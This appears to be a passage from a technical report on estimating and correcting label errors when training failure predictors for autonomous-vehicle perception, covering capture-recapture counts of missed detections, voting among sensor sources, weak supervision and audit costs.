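An order-of-magnitude estimate of ρ0 is enough to tell that one source is much worse than another, but not to correct a predictor's probabilities, because even small errors in ρ0 distort them badly.

### How many cars did the detector miss?

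The two cues of Ramanagopal and colleagues, which look for missed cars with a tracker and with a stereo pair, allow a small worked case. On KITTI, the tracker flagged 1,335 misses by the detector RRC, the stereo comparison flagged 1,509, and 493 were the same. If every flag is correct and the cues are independent, the tracker finds the same share of all misses as it finds of those flagged by stereo, which is 493/1,509, or 33%. The total is then

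1,335 × 1,509 / 493 ≈ 4,086.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Together, the cues flagged 2,351 different misses, so neither cue would have flagged about 1,735 others.

False flags can raise or lower this figure. If 10% of each cue's flags are false and the two cues share none of these false flags, the estimate falls to about 3,310. But a false detection that appears in the right-hand image and the previous frame, and not in the current left-hand image, can trigger both cues. If 100 of the 493 shared flags are false for this reason, and 10% of each cue's flags are still false overall, the estimate is about 4,150.

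The estimate also depends on the matching rule. In their comparison on game recordings, Ramanagopal and colleagues treated two flags as the same miss at an IoU of 0.7, and they describe the KITTI comparison as similar. Tracking and stereo shifting both displace boxes, so two flags on the same car were probably sometimes counted as separate misses. With 100 more matches, the estimate would be about 3,400.

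Misses that neither cue can detect are a larger problem. If the detector never finds a car in any frame or either camera image, the car never becomes a candidate and doesn't affect the overlap between the cues. The F1 scores discussed in the section on later frames suggest that the two cues together recovered only about a fifth of RRC's misses. If 2,351 flags are a fifth of the total, the detector missed about 12,000 cars, three times the estimate from the overlap. This figure is also rough because it assumes that nearly all boxes were correct, but allowing for 10% false flags still gives almost 10,000.

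The same calculation gives about 42,900 misses for the game recordings, based on 13,205 flags from the tracker, 8,572 from stereo and 2,637 flagged by both. The game supplies the position of every car, so researchers could check the formula against the actual number of misses before using it elsewhere.

### Merging the sources into one label

Voting is the simplest way to merge labels. In the next table, three independent sources each have a ρ0 of 1% and a ρ1 of 30%, and 2,000 of 100,000 moments are true failures.

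| Record a failure if | True failures recorded | False failures recorded |
|---|---|---|
| One given source flags it | 1,400 | 980 |
| Any source flags it | 1,946 | 2,911 |
| At least two flag it | 1,568 | 29 |
| All three flag it | 686 | 0 |

The two-vote rule removes nearly all false failures but recovers few of the missed failures. Its advantage also shrinks quickly when errors are correlated. Berk and colleagues' 2018 overview gives a formula for votes among equally reliable sensors with correlated errors. With a correlation of only 0.1, the formula gives 280 false failures here instead of 29, and 1,524 true ones.

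A trust order uses a different source for each condition. For example, a program could use lidar to label cars within 30 m that return at least 50 laser points, radar to label whether a vehicle is present in fog, and later frames to label parked cars that the robot has since passed. It would label everything else "unknown" or send it to a person. This approach can preserve radar labels in fog, where the other sources don't work. However, the label errors then change abruptly wherever the source changes. If perception fails 5% of the time at every distance, but the source used up to 30 m misses 10% of failures and the one used beyond misses 40%, the recorded failure rate falls from 4.5% to 3% at 30 m, and the predictor would wrongly learn that perception fails less often on distant objects.

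Machine-learning researchers use the term weak supervision for training on easily obtained but imperfect labels from several sources, often combined with learned weights. Estimating the sources' error rates can also provide these weights. Under Walter and Irwig's estimates for the X-ray readers, a worker flagged only by reader 1 has a 27% probability of having the condition, compared with 6% for a worker flagged only by reader 2. If readers 1 and 3 both flag the worker, the probability is 99%. A majority vote would treat the first two cases alike. A failure predictor can train directly on such probabilities, which preserves the uncertainty in the labels.

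Mistakes in the estimation carry over to the learned weights, though. In the fog example, the radar alone found 492 of the failures, and the learned weights would give each of them a 5% probability of being a failure. Auditing even 50 of these moments would show that the radar was right. The audit should therefore cover every combination of votes, not only each source's total.

Sending disagreements to annotators avoids choosing weights. In the fog example, the three sources disagree on 1,180 moments, just over 1% of the data. Reviewing these would raise the share of failures found from 50% with annotators alone to 84%, if the reviewers also see the radar data and later frames. Of the 328 failures that would still be missed, 324 are in fog.

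On KITTI, using both cues produced 76% more flags than the tracker alone and 56% more than stereo alone, which gives some measure of what a second source adds. The flags were not confirmed as misses, and the experiment did not train a failure predictor on them. Ramanagopal and colleagues also mapped flags from drives through Oxford and found several intersections with about twice as many flags per frame as similar intersections nearby. A developer could use such a map to decide where to send reviewers first. Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch (2024), in *Clustering and Anomaly Detection in Embedding Spaces*, train a network to represent the differences between independent sensors' estimates compactly. Grouping similar disagreements in this way could let a reviewer recognise a timing offset once instead of rejecting every flag it causes.

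### A labelling procedure and its costs

For a developer with several sources, these results suggest the following order of work.

1. Fix the error measure and the threshold, and set aside whole drives for testing.
2. Store each source's label separately, with "unknown" wherever the source has no usable measurement.
3. Audit a pilot sample from every condition and every combination of votes.
4. Accept the labels automatically where the audit shows that the sources are reliable, and send the remaining disagreements to reviewers.
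5. Draw a fresh audit sample from the finished labels, and estimate ρ0 and ρ1 for each condition with intervals.
6. Use those rates to correct the predictor, or label more data where the intervals are too wide.

The next table estimates the human work for 100,000 moments with the three independent sources from the voting example. It assumes two minutes for an ordinary judgment and five for an audit, and excludes the pilot, sensors and computing.

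| Work | Moments | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judging everything by hand | 100,000 | 3,333 |
| Reviewing every disagreement | 4,171 | 139 |
| Auditing 500 labelled failures and 2,000 labelled successes | 2,500 | 208 |

The audit takes longer than the review, but without it a developer could not tell whether the label sources make independent errors or share a weakness, as in the fog example. After the review, 2,000 randomly chosen samples labeled as successes would contain about one missed failure if the errors were independent, and about seven if the sources shared a weakness in fog.

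Both error rates depend on the perception system as well as on the label sources, because a new detector may share more or fewer misses with the reference than the old one did. A developer therefore needs to estimate both rates again after every major update. This takes little extra work if the auditors recorded where each object actually was and not just whether the old output was a failure.
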